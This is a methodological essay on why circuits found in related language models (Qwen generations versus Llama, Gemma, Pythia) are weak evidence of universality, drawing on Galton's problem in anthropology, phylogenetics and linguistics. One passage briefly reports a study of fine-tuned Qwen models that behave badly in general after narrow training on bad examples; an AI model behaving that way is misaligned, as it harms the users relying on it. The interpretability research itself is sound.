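The best-known early version of this problem comes from anthropology. In 1889 Edward Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together. He hoped to infer from these pairings that the customs depended on "causes acting over the whole range of mankind". In more than thirty peoples, for example, parents took a name from their child, so that a man with a daughter called Mary became "father of Mary". Fourteen of these peoples also required husbands to avoid their wives' relatives, "whereas accident might have given four", Tylor wrote.

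The figure of four seems to come from the ordinary calculation for two unconnected customs. If 30 of 350 peoples have one custom and about 45 have the other, then about four (30 × 45 / 350) should have both by chance. That calculation treats each people as a separate trial. If several of the fourteen peoples with both customs inherited them from one ancestral people, or adopted them from a neighbour, the customs may have come together independently only a few times.

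The statistician Francis Galton raised this objection in the *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* that appeared with Tylor's paper. According to *Parasites and politics*, an article on statistical controls in cross-cultural research, his point was that customs derived from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. Some of Tylor's cases are hard to explain that way, since he found the naming custom among both the Bechuana of southern Africa and the Kasias of India, who are unlikely to share a recent ancestor. Agreement between those two peoples is stronger evidence than agreement between two neighbouring peoples, just as agreement between a Qwen model and a Llama model is stronger evidence than agreement between two Qwen models. However, Tylor's count gave every people the same weight.

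Naroll (1961), in *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*, separated "historical" associations, which spread from one society to another, from "functional" ones, which arise because one trait leads to the other. He also allowed for mixtures of both. One of his solutions was to measure the distances between similar societies along a route and throw out repetitions that lay too close together. Other anthropologists built samples with few closely related cultures. Both methods have the same effect as keeping one Qwen model and dropping the other three.

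Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, because related species inherit traits from shared ancestors. In a 1985 paper, Joseph Felsenstein imagined forty species made up of two groups of twenty close relatives. A plot of, say, brain size against body size would show forty points and an apparently strong correlation. But if the members of each group are nearly identical, the plot contains little more than two independent points, and a straight line fits any two points. Biologists now account for this by including the family tree in their statistics, so that each branch contributes only the change that happened along it.

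Linguists have borrowed these methods and found that the correction can either support or undermine a claim. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) tested two claims about the world's languages. One is that languages that put grammatical markers before a word also tend to put words like "in" and "on" before the noun, as prepositions. In his data, 92% of strongly prefixing languages have prepositions, compared with 21% of strongly suffixing ones. The other claim is that languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds. He analysed both claims first as if languages were independent, and then with a family tree and an additional effect for each family.

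| | Prefixes and prepositions | Speakers and sounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | 422 | 1,182 |
| Correlation, treating languages as independent | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Correlation between families | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between changes along the tree | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| 95% credible interval for those changes | 0.07 to 0.62 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

Both claims look solid if every language counts separately. The claim about prepositions still holds when the analysis follows changes along the family tree, since languages that become more prefixing also tend to move towards prepositions. The link between speakers and sounds disappears, even with more than a thousand languages. Jäger concludes that neither directly influences the other, and that geography and historical accident probably explain why some families are high on both. The analysis also fitted the data far better with the tree than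 without it.

He also compared the tree with a simpler correction that uses only family labels. With labels alone, the interval for prefixes and prepositions within families ran from −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to be informative. Under this correction, Spanish counts as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Similarly, the label "Qwen" counts Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as no more closely related than Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, even though the two Qwen3 models learned from the same text and from closely related teachers. A single r for all four models is a simplification for the same reason.

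Jäger's estimates also show that r depends on the trait. In his model, the correlation between two languages due to their shared branches falls off as e^(−λt), where t is the length of the path between them on the tree and λ is the rate at which the trait's value becomes independent of its earlier values. He estimates λ at 0.135 for prefixing and 0.051 for the position of words like "in". For two languages ten units apart, this gives a correlation of 0.26 for prefixing and 0.60 for the position of words like "in", before the additional family effect. Circuits are likely to vary in the same way. Across Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, r should be high for a circuit that depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers and low for one that depends on the query biases in Qwen2.5's attention heads, because Qwen3 has no query biases.

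The comparison with linguistics is limited, partly because linguists have dozens of families and a typical circuit study has two or three. Jäger's tests also concern whether two traits change together, while a claim of generality is usually about whether one trait is present at all. In both fields, though, the number of cases is weak evidence until you know how they are related. Even in fields where this problem is known, researchers don't always act on it. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited studies comparing countries on economic development and values, and found that few controlled for relatedness. In their simulations, most of the common controls didn't remove enough of the false positives.

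Spurious results of this kind can look convincing. In *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, Roberts and Winters (2013) explain that shared descent and borrowing make a sample look larger than it is. Jäger recounts that they illustrated the danger with a correlation between tonal languages and acacia trees.

### Objections

Finding a circuit in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is still informative, because it shows that the circuit persists despite changes to the attention heads and the training text. For example, if someone suspects that the circuit exists only because of Qwen2.5's query biases, finding it in Qwen3 is strong evidence against that explanation.

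How much less the second result counts depends on whether Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 differ in the suspected cause. In the example with three explanations, "family trait" gave the circuit a 0.9 chance of appearing in Qwen3. If the cause had changed enough between generations to lower this chance to 0.7, finding the circuit in Qwen3 would put the probability of "general" at 0.50 and that of "family trait" at 0.39. If the chance fell to 0.2, Qwen3 would be as good a test as Llama. But the two generations use the same tokenizer, so Qwen3 cannot test whether Qwen models compare numbers this way because of how they split them into tokens.

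A second objection is that all language models are related, so there is no reason to single out Qwen. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) supports the premise, noting that even separate models aren't independent because developers typically train them on similar data, such as Common Crawl, and train newer models on synthetic text. Neighbouring languages similarly borrow from each other, which Jäger's family tree doesn't capture.

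Shared web text weakens the evidence from Llama without making it worthless. Suppose it raises the chance of finding a Qwen family trait in Llama from 0.2 to 0.5. Success in Llama alone then brings the probability of "general" to 0.56 instead of 0.69, which is still higher than the 0.45 from success in Qwen3. The effective number of models also depends on how related they are. Six models from six developers, with a correlation of r = 0.3 between any two, count as 2.4 independent models, while six siblings with r = 0.8 count as 1.2.

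Common ancestry also matters less if the claim already includes it. If the claim is that transformers trained on web text learn this circuit, the evidence is no weaker because every model in the panel was trained on web text, since that training is part of the proposed cause. But if the claim is that any transformer that can compare numbers must use this circuit, training on web text could instead explain why the models share it, and testing more models trained on web text won't rule that out.

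Researchers who only want to make a claim about Qwen don't need to test Llama. "Qwen models have this circuit" is true whether the circuit is a family trait or general, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two hypotheses. Finding the circuit in Qwen3 raises that sum from 0.67 to 0.90, and then finding it in Llama raises it only to 0.96. Some claims need only one model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* notes that much research on language models tests claims of the form "there is a model that can do this".

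Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to decide in advance how far they intend to generalise across models and versions, and to keep their conclusions within what they have demonstrated. This applies to claims about Qwen, since the family contains several generations and many sizes. Four checkpoints of one generation would share that generation's training text, so they would be weak evidence about the next one. Even four checkpoints drawn from both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 can't support a claim about Qwen3.5, where three-quarters of the layers have no attention heads in which to look for the circuit.

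## What it means to find the same circuit in two models

Before researchers can discount evidence from related models, they have to decide what counts as finding a circuit in both. Bhardia and colleagues traced number comparison mainly to heads 5 and 7 of layer 24 in Qwen2.5-3B and to heads 1 and 11 of layer 17 in Qwen3-1.7B. They treat these as the same circuit and what they found in Llama as something different. Whether they are right depends on what must match for two circuits to count as the same.

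### Why head numbers don't correspond

Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum makes no difference. If you swapped all the weights of heads 5 and 7 in a layer, the model would give the same output for every input, but a circuit that used head 5 would now use head 7. With grouped-query attention, you would swap whole groups, or two heads within a group. Training starts from random weights, so nothing pushes head 5 towards the same function in two separate runs.

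In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that two heads in layer 4 of a small model link adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained that model from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect the same two heads to do this. Some broader claim might carry over, but the researchers would have to say what it is.

Head numbers do correspond when models start from the same weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks at three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that behave badly in general after training on narrow sets of bad examples. It reports that heads at the same locations contribute to this behaviour in all three.

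### Levels at which circuits can match

For models with separate starting weights, researchers can compare circuits at several levels:

| Level | Two circuits match if | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative depth | Their main components are about the same fraction of the way through the network | Divide the layer number by the number of layers |
| Role | Both have components that do the same jobs | Patch or disable components and compare the effects |
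| Order of steps | Components with the same roles feed each other in the same order | Path patching |
| Algorithm | They reach the answer through the same intermediate results | Test for those intermediate results |
| Representation | Their vectors encode the information in the same form | Compare the vectors, or train a simple classifier to read them |

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence". Three (position, function and relations to other components) roughly match the first three rows. The other two are when a component appears in training and where it lies in the space of possible weights. He considers only function strictly necessary, though agreement on the others makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same.

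Trott tested two of these axes on 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. Pythia, a set of open models built for research, includes nine versions of each of several sizes, trained on the same data from different random starts. Across four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, 1-back heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The location of these heads varied more. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, so a component's location can vary even between models that differ only in their random start. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so his results don't yet establish that the heads share a function.

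*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that use it in many different ways and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. A second set of prompts put the same keyword where it has no grammatical role, such as in a comment. Of the neurons found with the first set of prompts, the fraction not found with the second measures how much of the circuit responds to the construct and not just to the word.

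The two models ranked the constructs similarly on this measure, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the measure peaked around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and at layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model. For six simple Python keywords, including "break" and "import", the Qwen circuits were already large at layers 2 and 3, while the DeepSeek circuits were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. Some of these differences may come from the method, which counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5. Typical outputs may be larger in one model, or in some layers, than in others.

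Algorithms are harder to compare because researchers often don't know the algorithm in either model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing either algorithm. They alter parts of a model that its circuit doesn't use to make a variant that should still run the same algorithm. Then they check whether the model's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the other model is then as good a match as the variant.

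To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list and two count its entries. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. However, models in the same family may also have similar vectors because they learned from the same text, so the scores may not reflect the algorithm alone.

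Two circuits can also have different components and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should answer "D". They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits per model, 75 in all. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, and so did circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band. Yet edges found with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

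Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests did detect a difference in those models. A researcher who compared only the Pythia models' lists of edges would therefore have reported several mechanisms, although the tests give no reliable evidence of more than one.

Nobody can run this transfer test directly between Qwen and Llama, because an edge in one has no numbered counterpart in the other. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues get around this for image models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* by training a shared set of features on a pair of models. For each pair, a few hundred features in both models' circuits were enough for 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features were in only one model's circuit.

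Representations can look alike without being equally usable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999. They looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform. For a period T, it computes

F = (1/√1000) × Σ e(n) × e^(−2πin/T)

where e(n) is the vector for the number n and the sum runs over all thousand numbers. If F is large at T = 10, part of the vector repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and word vectors from before transformers.

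They then tested whether a linear classifier could read the last digit from the vector. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) on the same text, and scored the classifiers on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 85 for the transformer and 78 for the Gated DeltaNet model, but was at chance for the LSTM, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

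A peak can exist without a readable digit. Suppose each number is written as r + 10m, where r is the last digit, and its vector is the single number Ar + Bm. The last digit contributes the same repeating pattern whatever B is. If A is 1 and B is tiny, all the numbers ending in 3 have values close to 3, and a classifier can pick them out. If A and B are both 1, then 4, 13 and 22 all have the value 4, and no classifier can recover their last digits. A researcher who compared only the peaks would conclude that the LSTM and the transformer represent numbers the same way.

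### Descent and convergence

Even when two circuits match at the right level, the reason for the match matters. Biologists distinguish between similarity by descent and by convergence, and the forelimbs of bats and birds show both. The bones are similar by descent, because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor, but the use of the limbs for flight is convergent, because their ancestors evolved wings separately.

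Universality is the claim that separately trained networks converge on the same circuit. If fine-tuned models inherit a circuit from the same starting weights, it has arisen only once, however many of them contain it. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are a less clear case, because Qwen3 probably learned its circuits in training rather than inheriting them with Qwen2.5's weights. But if the tokenizer or training text they share produced the circuit in both, the similarity still has a single source and supports universality no better than inherited weights would.

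A claim that a feature is universal should include what caused different systems to converge on it. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both swim fast, which supports a claim about fast swimmers but not about animals in general. Fu and colleagues describe the peaks in number vectors as convergent evolution driven by shared training data and tokenization. They found the same peaks without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in text. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, a transformer still learned the peaks, but the classifier fell to chance. The peaks are therefore good evidence about models trained on human text, but weak evidence that transformers need them for arithmetic.

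Arbitrary details can help researchers tell whether models inherited a circuit from a common ancestor or developed it independently. A bird could fly with a different arrangement of bones, so the shared arrangement suggests common ancestry. Similarly, bad behaviour doesn't require particular head numbers, so the matching heads in the three fine-tuned Qwen models suggest that the match comes from their common starting weights. Features that any solution needs, such as access to both numbers in a comparison, are less informative because they would appear in either case.

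### The greater-than study

Bhardia and colleagues present their study as a test of universality. They gave each of six models 1,000 random comparisons of four-digit numbers and counted an answer as correct if the right word, "Yes" or "No", had the higher logit. All six got at least 98% right. The researchers then patched each head's output at the last position.

| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third | Relative depth of strongest | Strongest head's share of top-ten total |
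| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L24H5: 0.37 | L24H7: 0.20 | L24H0: 0.07 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | L17H1: 0.32 | L17H11: 0.28 | L15H9: 0.17 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | L22H5: 0.33 | L23H0: 0.17 | L27H8: 0.16 | 0.61 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L18H15: 0.22 | L20H1: 0.13 | L18H4: 0.12 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | L15H4: 0.23 | L13H21: 0.09 | L31H3: 0.07 | 0.47 | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | L25H8: 0.08 | L38H14: 0.07 | L31H3: 0.07 | 0.60 | 16% |

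L24H5 means head 5 of layer 24. The last column shows the strongest head's score divided by the sum of the ten highest scores, which roughly measures how concentrated the effect is.

Next, the researchers looked for the layer where the answer first becomes visible. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted each prompt on the first two. In Qwen2.5-3B, "Yes" and "No" prompts overlap in the input to layer 24 but form separate groups in the input to layer 25. The outputs of heads 5 and 7 also separate the two groups. Adding a multiple of the main direction to either head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion, and often reversed the answer. The researchers concluded that these heads create the "greater than" signal rather than just pass it on. The other three Qwen models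 showed the same pattern, and their groups separated just after the layer of the strongest head.

In Llama the groups are already separate in the input to layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma they begin to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues therefore conclude that Qwen models share a localised circuit, while in Llama and Gemma the signal appears earlier and many heads contribute to it. They acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have a circuit too spread out for their methods to find, but maintain that the Qwen circuit isn't universal.

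### How well the contrast holds up

The head scores support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama. Bhardia and colleagues write that the top heads in Llama and Gemma don't stand out sharply from the others. But Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as much as its second, a higher ratio than in any of the four Qwen models. It also accounts for a larger share of the top ten heads' total score than the strongest head does in three of those four models. Its score of 0.23 is slightly above the 0.22 of Qwen2.5-7B's strongest head.

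Scores also vary within one model. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 5 of layer 24 scored 0.27 on two-digit numbers, 0.37 on four-digit numbers and 0.47 on eight-digit numbers. That range is wider than the gap between Llama's strongest head and Qwen2.5-3B's on four-digit numbers. How concentrated a circuit is may also depend on the type of attention, as *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) argues, so concentration is weak evidence about the algorithm.

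For Llama, then, the contrast depends on the layer where the two groups separate. The plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, so they would miss a difference between "Yes" and "No" prompts that could exist along another direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the answer becomes one of the largest differences between prompts at layer 24, but it may have been present earlier in a weaker form. A classifier trained on the full vector at each layer would settle whether it was, and would be easy to run on all six models.

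The two models might also compute the answer in the same way but copy it to the final position at different layers. One model could compare the numbers at an earlier token, such as the last digit of the second number, and its layer-24 heads could then copy the result to the final position. In Llama, an earlier head could do the same copying. If the plots show the final position, where the researchers patched the heads, the answer would appear at layer 24 even if the heads there only copied it.

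The connections between heads don't match well even within Qwen. In Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest path runs from layer 20 to layer 24 and has an effect of 0.15. Qwen3-1.7B has a similar path into its strongest head, with an effect of 0.25, and a stronger one (0.40) earlier in the chain. But the strongest path reported for Qwen2.5-7B has an effect of only 0.06, and the strongest in Qwen3-4B has an effect of 0.02. In each generation, the smaller model has the stronger paths, so relatedness alone doesn't explain the difference.

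Bhardia and colleagues also describe separate routes in the circuit for promoting "Yes" and "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, head 5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 7 to one that promotes "No". In Qwen3-1.7B, head 11 of layer 17 contributes most to the main "Yes" neuron, but head 9, which isn't among the ten strongest heads, contributes most to the main "No" neuron. The researchers say all the Qwen models have this structure, but their tables of neuron scores cover only these two.

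They didn't trace paths in Llama or Gemma because they saw no clear set of heads to start from. That is reasonable for Gemma but less convincing for Llama, since they did trace paths in Qwen2.5-7B, whose strongest head scores slightly lower than Llama's. As a result, we can't tell from this study whether the steps happen in a different order in Llama than in Qwen.

Relative depth gives yet another grouping. The strongest head is 0.61 to 0.67 of the way through the Qwen models, 0.60 of the way through Gemma and 0.47 of the way through Llama, so Llama is the only outlier on this measure.

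The number of successes depends on which level the researcher chooses:

| What counts as finding the circuit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A head with a score above 0.2 | 5 of 6 models (all but Gemma) |
| Answers separate just after the strongest head's layer | 4 of 6 (only Qwen) |
| A path between heads with an effect above 0.1 | 2 of the 4 tested (one from each Qwen generation) |

The choice greatly affects how strongly the results support a claim of generality. Under the invented probabilities used earlier for the three explanations, the probability that the circuit is general is 0.02 after three further successes in Qwen and failures in both Llama and Gemma. If Llama counts as a success, the probability is 0.36.

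The models also differ in their training, which could affect the comparison. Llama and Gemma are both instruction-tuned. Judging by their names, the two Qwen2.5 models are base models, while the two Qwen3 models, like Llama and Gemma, have had further training. Instruction tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Llama and Gemma look different from the Qwen models, but testing their base versions would be a simple check.

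Llama also tokenizes the numbers differently. In the four-digit prompts, the first number starts at position 3 in every model, but the second starts at position 7 in Llama and position 9 in Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, so Llama uses two fewer tokens for the first number. Fu and colleagues report that the Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it presumably splits "1987" into "198" and "7", while the others split it into four digits.

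This makes the task easier to solve from the first token. If the prompts draw numbers evenly from 1000 to 9999, the first digits differ in 8 out of 9 pairs, or 89%. A Qwen model that used only the first digit would fall well short of the measured 99.7% or more, so it must also use later digits. In Llama, the first tokens differ in 899 out of 900 pairs, so it could almost always answer by comparing those two tokens. That might explain why the answer appears earlier in Llama, but not why Gemma, which has the same positions as Qwen, has the most spread-out scores of all.

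An older study of GPT-2 small suggests that the division of labour between attention heads and MLPs can differ further. Its prompts give the year a war began, such as 1732, and the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to supply final digits above 32. According to the summary in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), attention heads carry the starting year to the final position, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 make the comparison. In Bhardia and colleagues' account of Qwen, the heads produce the "greater than" signal. Although both tasks are called "greater-than", the GPT-2 prompts ask for a number and the Qwen prompts ask for "Yes" or "No", so the difference between the circuits may come from the task rather than the model.

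### System prompts: a clearer difference between families

Usama and Chang (2026) found a much clearer separation between families in *The System Prompt Illusion*, a study of system prompts, which are the instructions a developer puts before the user's message. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 20 system prompts and 100 user queries. For each layer, they measured how much a system prompt changes the model's representation of the same query, but they didn't look for circuits.

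Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take the vectors for the tokens at one layer, once without the system prompt (X) and once with it (Y). Subtract the average vector from each set. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets have the same arrangement, even if one is a rotated or uniformly scaled version of the other, and it falls towards 0 as the arrangements become less alike. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA was below 0.95, and called the fraction of changed layers the penetration. When they compared activations under the same prompt, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They put the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their own figures give about 16, which is still a comfortable margin.

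| Family | Models | Penetration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 3.6%, 13.9%, 17.9%, 18.8%, 19.4%, 20.1% |
| Llama | 3.2-3B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, 3.1-70B | 35.7%, 59.4%, 64.2% |
| Gemma | 1-2B, 2-2B, 2-9B | 33.3%, 46.2%, 45.2% |
| One model each | SmolLM2, InternLM-2.5, Phi-3.5, Mistral, OLMo-2 | 4.2%, 31.2%, 37.5%, 50.0%, 68.8% |

Nvidia derived Nemotron-Nano-8B from Llama 3.1. Every Qwen model is below every Llama and Gemma model, despite large differences in size. A system prompt changes one of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, five of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and ten of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. SmolLM2-1.7B is the only non-Qwen model in the Qwen models' range.

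These figures also give an estimate of r, the correlation between models of the same family, because three families contribute more than one model. A one-way analysis of variance on the 17 percentages, with the Llama-based models as one family and the Gemma models as another, gives an r of about 0.8. At that correlation, the six Qwen models count as about 1.2 independent models. The estimate is rough because five of the eight families have only one model, and it applies to penetration, not to circuits.

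Another result of the study does hold across families. In the 14 models below 32B, instructions to adopt a persona changed an average of 50.3% of layers, while safety instructions changed 7.3%. The ranking was the same in Qwen2.5-72B (33.0% and 5.1%) and Llama-3.1-70B (81.5% and 9.1%). So the ranking looks general, but the amount of change depends on the family. The ranking of constructs was likewise the same in Wilam's two coding models, but the models processed them in different places.

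Usama and Chang also checked whether the changed layers affect behaviour. They ran each model with a system prompt and replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this had a larger effect on how much of the output looked like code than the same replacement in the five least changed layers. The exception was SmolLM2, which has hardly any changed layers. The measure therefore tracks changes that affect the output, but two models with similar penetration may still process the prompt through different components.

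The differences between families may come partly from the chat template, the fixed format in which a model receives its instructions and messages. Usama and Chang used each model's official template, and they note that differences in templates and prompt lengths complicate comparisons across models. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one. The run "without" a system prompt would then already contain one, so adding another would seem to change less. If every model in a family used such a template, they would all score low for a reason unrelated to how their layers work.

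All six Qwen models belong to one generation, so the study doesn't show whether Qwen3 would also score low. The Gemma results give some reason not to assume it would. Penetration at the 2B size rose from 33.3% in Gemma 1 to 46.2% in Gemma 2, while the 2B and 9B models within Gemma 2 differ by only one percentage point.

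## Separating architecture from training lineage

The system-prompt results separate Qwen from Llama and Gemma but don't show why they differ. The Qwen models have their own tokenizer, training text, chat template and developer, and any of these could be the cause. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare circuits in two families and report a finding "across architectures". A family combines an architecture with everything the developer did to train it, so two families usually differ in both.

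König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. They define the effect of, say, a new type of attention as the difference in expected outcome with and without it, for an otherwise identical training recipe. Researchers who compare existing models can't keep the rest of the recipe the same. For example, newer families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmark tasks. Both changed over the same years, so release date is a confounder. It is linked to both architecture and score, and can make them look connected when they aren't. To credit the architecture, a researcher has to assume that the models with the new design would otherwise have scored like the models without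 it, and König and colleagues point out that data on existing models can't test that assumption.

### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention (MHA), with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention (GQA). The tasks were completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", recalling facts such as the capital of France, and induction, where the model sees "A B … A" and should answer "B". For each task, he disabled attention heads, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

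| Model | Attention | Names | Induction | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | MHA | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | MHA | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MHA | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GQA | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses only facts that all three models in the family can recall. Venkatesh attributes the difference to attention type. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set of values, which he argues can become a bottleneck. He acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and that separating these from attention would take matched models trained with and without GQA. He still considers GQA the simplest explanation, and the title and abstract attribute the difference to architecture without this caveat.

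Adding more sizes of each model wouldn't help. Suppose the number of ablations, y, depends on attention type and on everything else the Qwen team did differently:

y = a + b × (uses GQA) + c × (trained by the Qwen team)

The architecture and training lineage variables are both 0 for every Pythia model and 1 for every Qwen model, so the data only determine the sum of their coefficients, b + c. On induction, the two Pythia models that can do the task need 25 ablations on average and the Qwen models need 4.7, so b + c is about −20. The results fit equally well if b is −20 and c is 0, or the other way round. Adding Qwen2.5-14B wouldn't separate the two effects, because both variables would be 1 for that model too.

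Treating the six models as independent also understates the probability that the difference arose by chance. On the name task, every Qwen model needs fewer ablations than every Pythia model. If the six models were independent and attention type made no difference, the three Qwen models, which use GQA, would have the three lowest counts one time in 20. If results within each family were perfectly correlated, there would be only two independent cases, and Qwen would have the lower counts half the time.

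The two families may not have received the same intervention. Disabling one set of values in a GQA model affects every query head that shares it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. In a Pythia model it affects only one. The heads that Venkatesh lists as most important for factual recall in the three Qwen models are numbers 7, 6 and 0. Each is the first in its group, which is what a search would return if all the heads in a group got the same score. If so, a single ablation in Qwen removes more query heads than the two to five that break the name task in Pythia, and the contrast between the families on that task disappears. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could remove up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

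The gap in factual recall is too large to explain this way, but the comparison has other problems. Venkatesh prompted the two families differently, giving the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen models questions to answer. The number of ablations needed for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4 when he instead used every fact the model knows. In the two larger Qwen models, names and facts both depend on layer 0, where damage could disrupt the processing of almost any input. His controls disabled heads in other layers. A better control would disable a different set of values in layer 0, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has one other set to try.

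There is also some evidence that GQA doesn't guarantee a concentrated circuit. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B use GQA too, but Bhardia and colleagues found that number comparison in Gemma was spread over many heads.

### Sixteen models from eight families

A panel with several families of each attention type could better separate architecture from training lineage, because attention type would no longer coincide with one developer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses a larger panel, but five of its eight families have only one model each, and Qwen has the most.

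| Family | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 72B |
| Llama | 3.2-3B, Nemotron-8B, 3.1-70B |
| Gemma | 1-2B, 2-2B, 2-9B |
| One model each | SmolLM2-1.7B, Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, InternLM-2.5-7B |

The study used CKA to compare the activations of each pair of models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main analysis excludes the two largest models, leaving 14 models and 91 pairs. Of those pairs, 46 include at least one Qwen model, so anything peculiar to Qwen affects about half of the comparisons in the average.

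For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before this decision point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models represent problems similarly but answer them differently. They therefore expect circuits that process input to carry over between architectures, but expect that circuits for late-layer reasoning mostly will not.

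One of the paper's controls weakens the first half of that prediction. Randomly initialised models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models share no training text, so their similarity has to come from the design of the networks and from the prompts. The similarity of 0.875 before the decision point is no higher than one would expect from those two causes. The second half is also in doubt, because the paper reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point.

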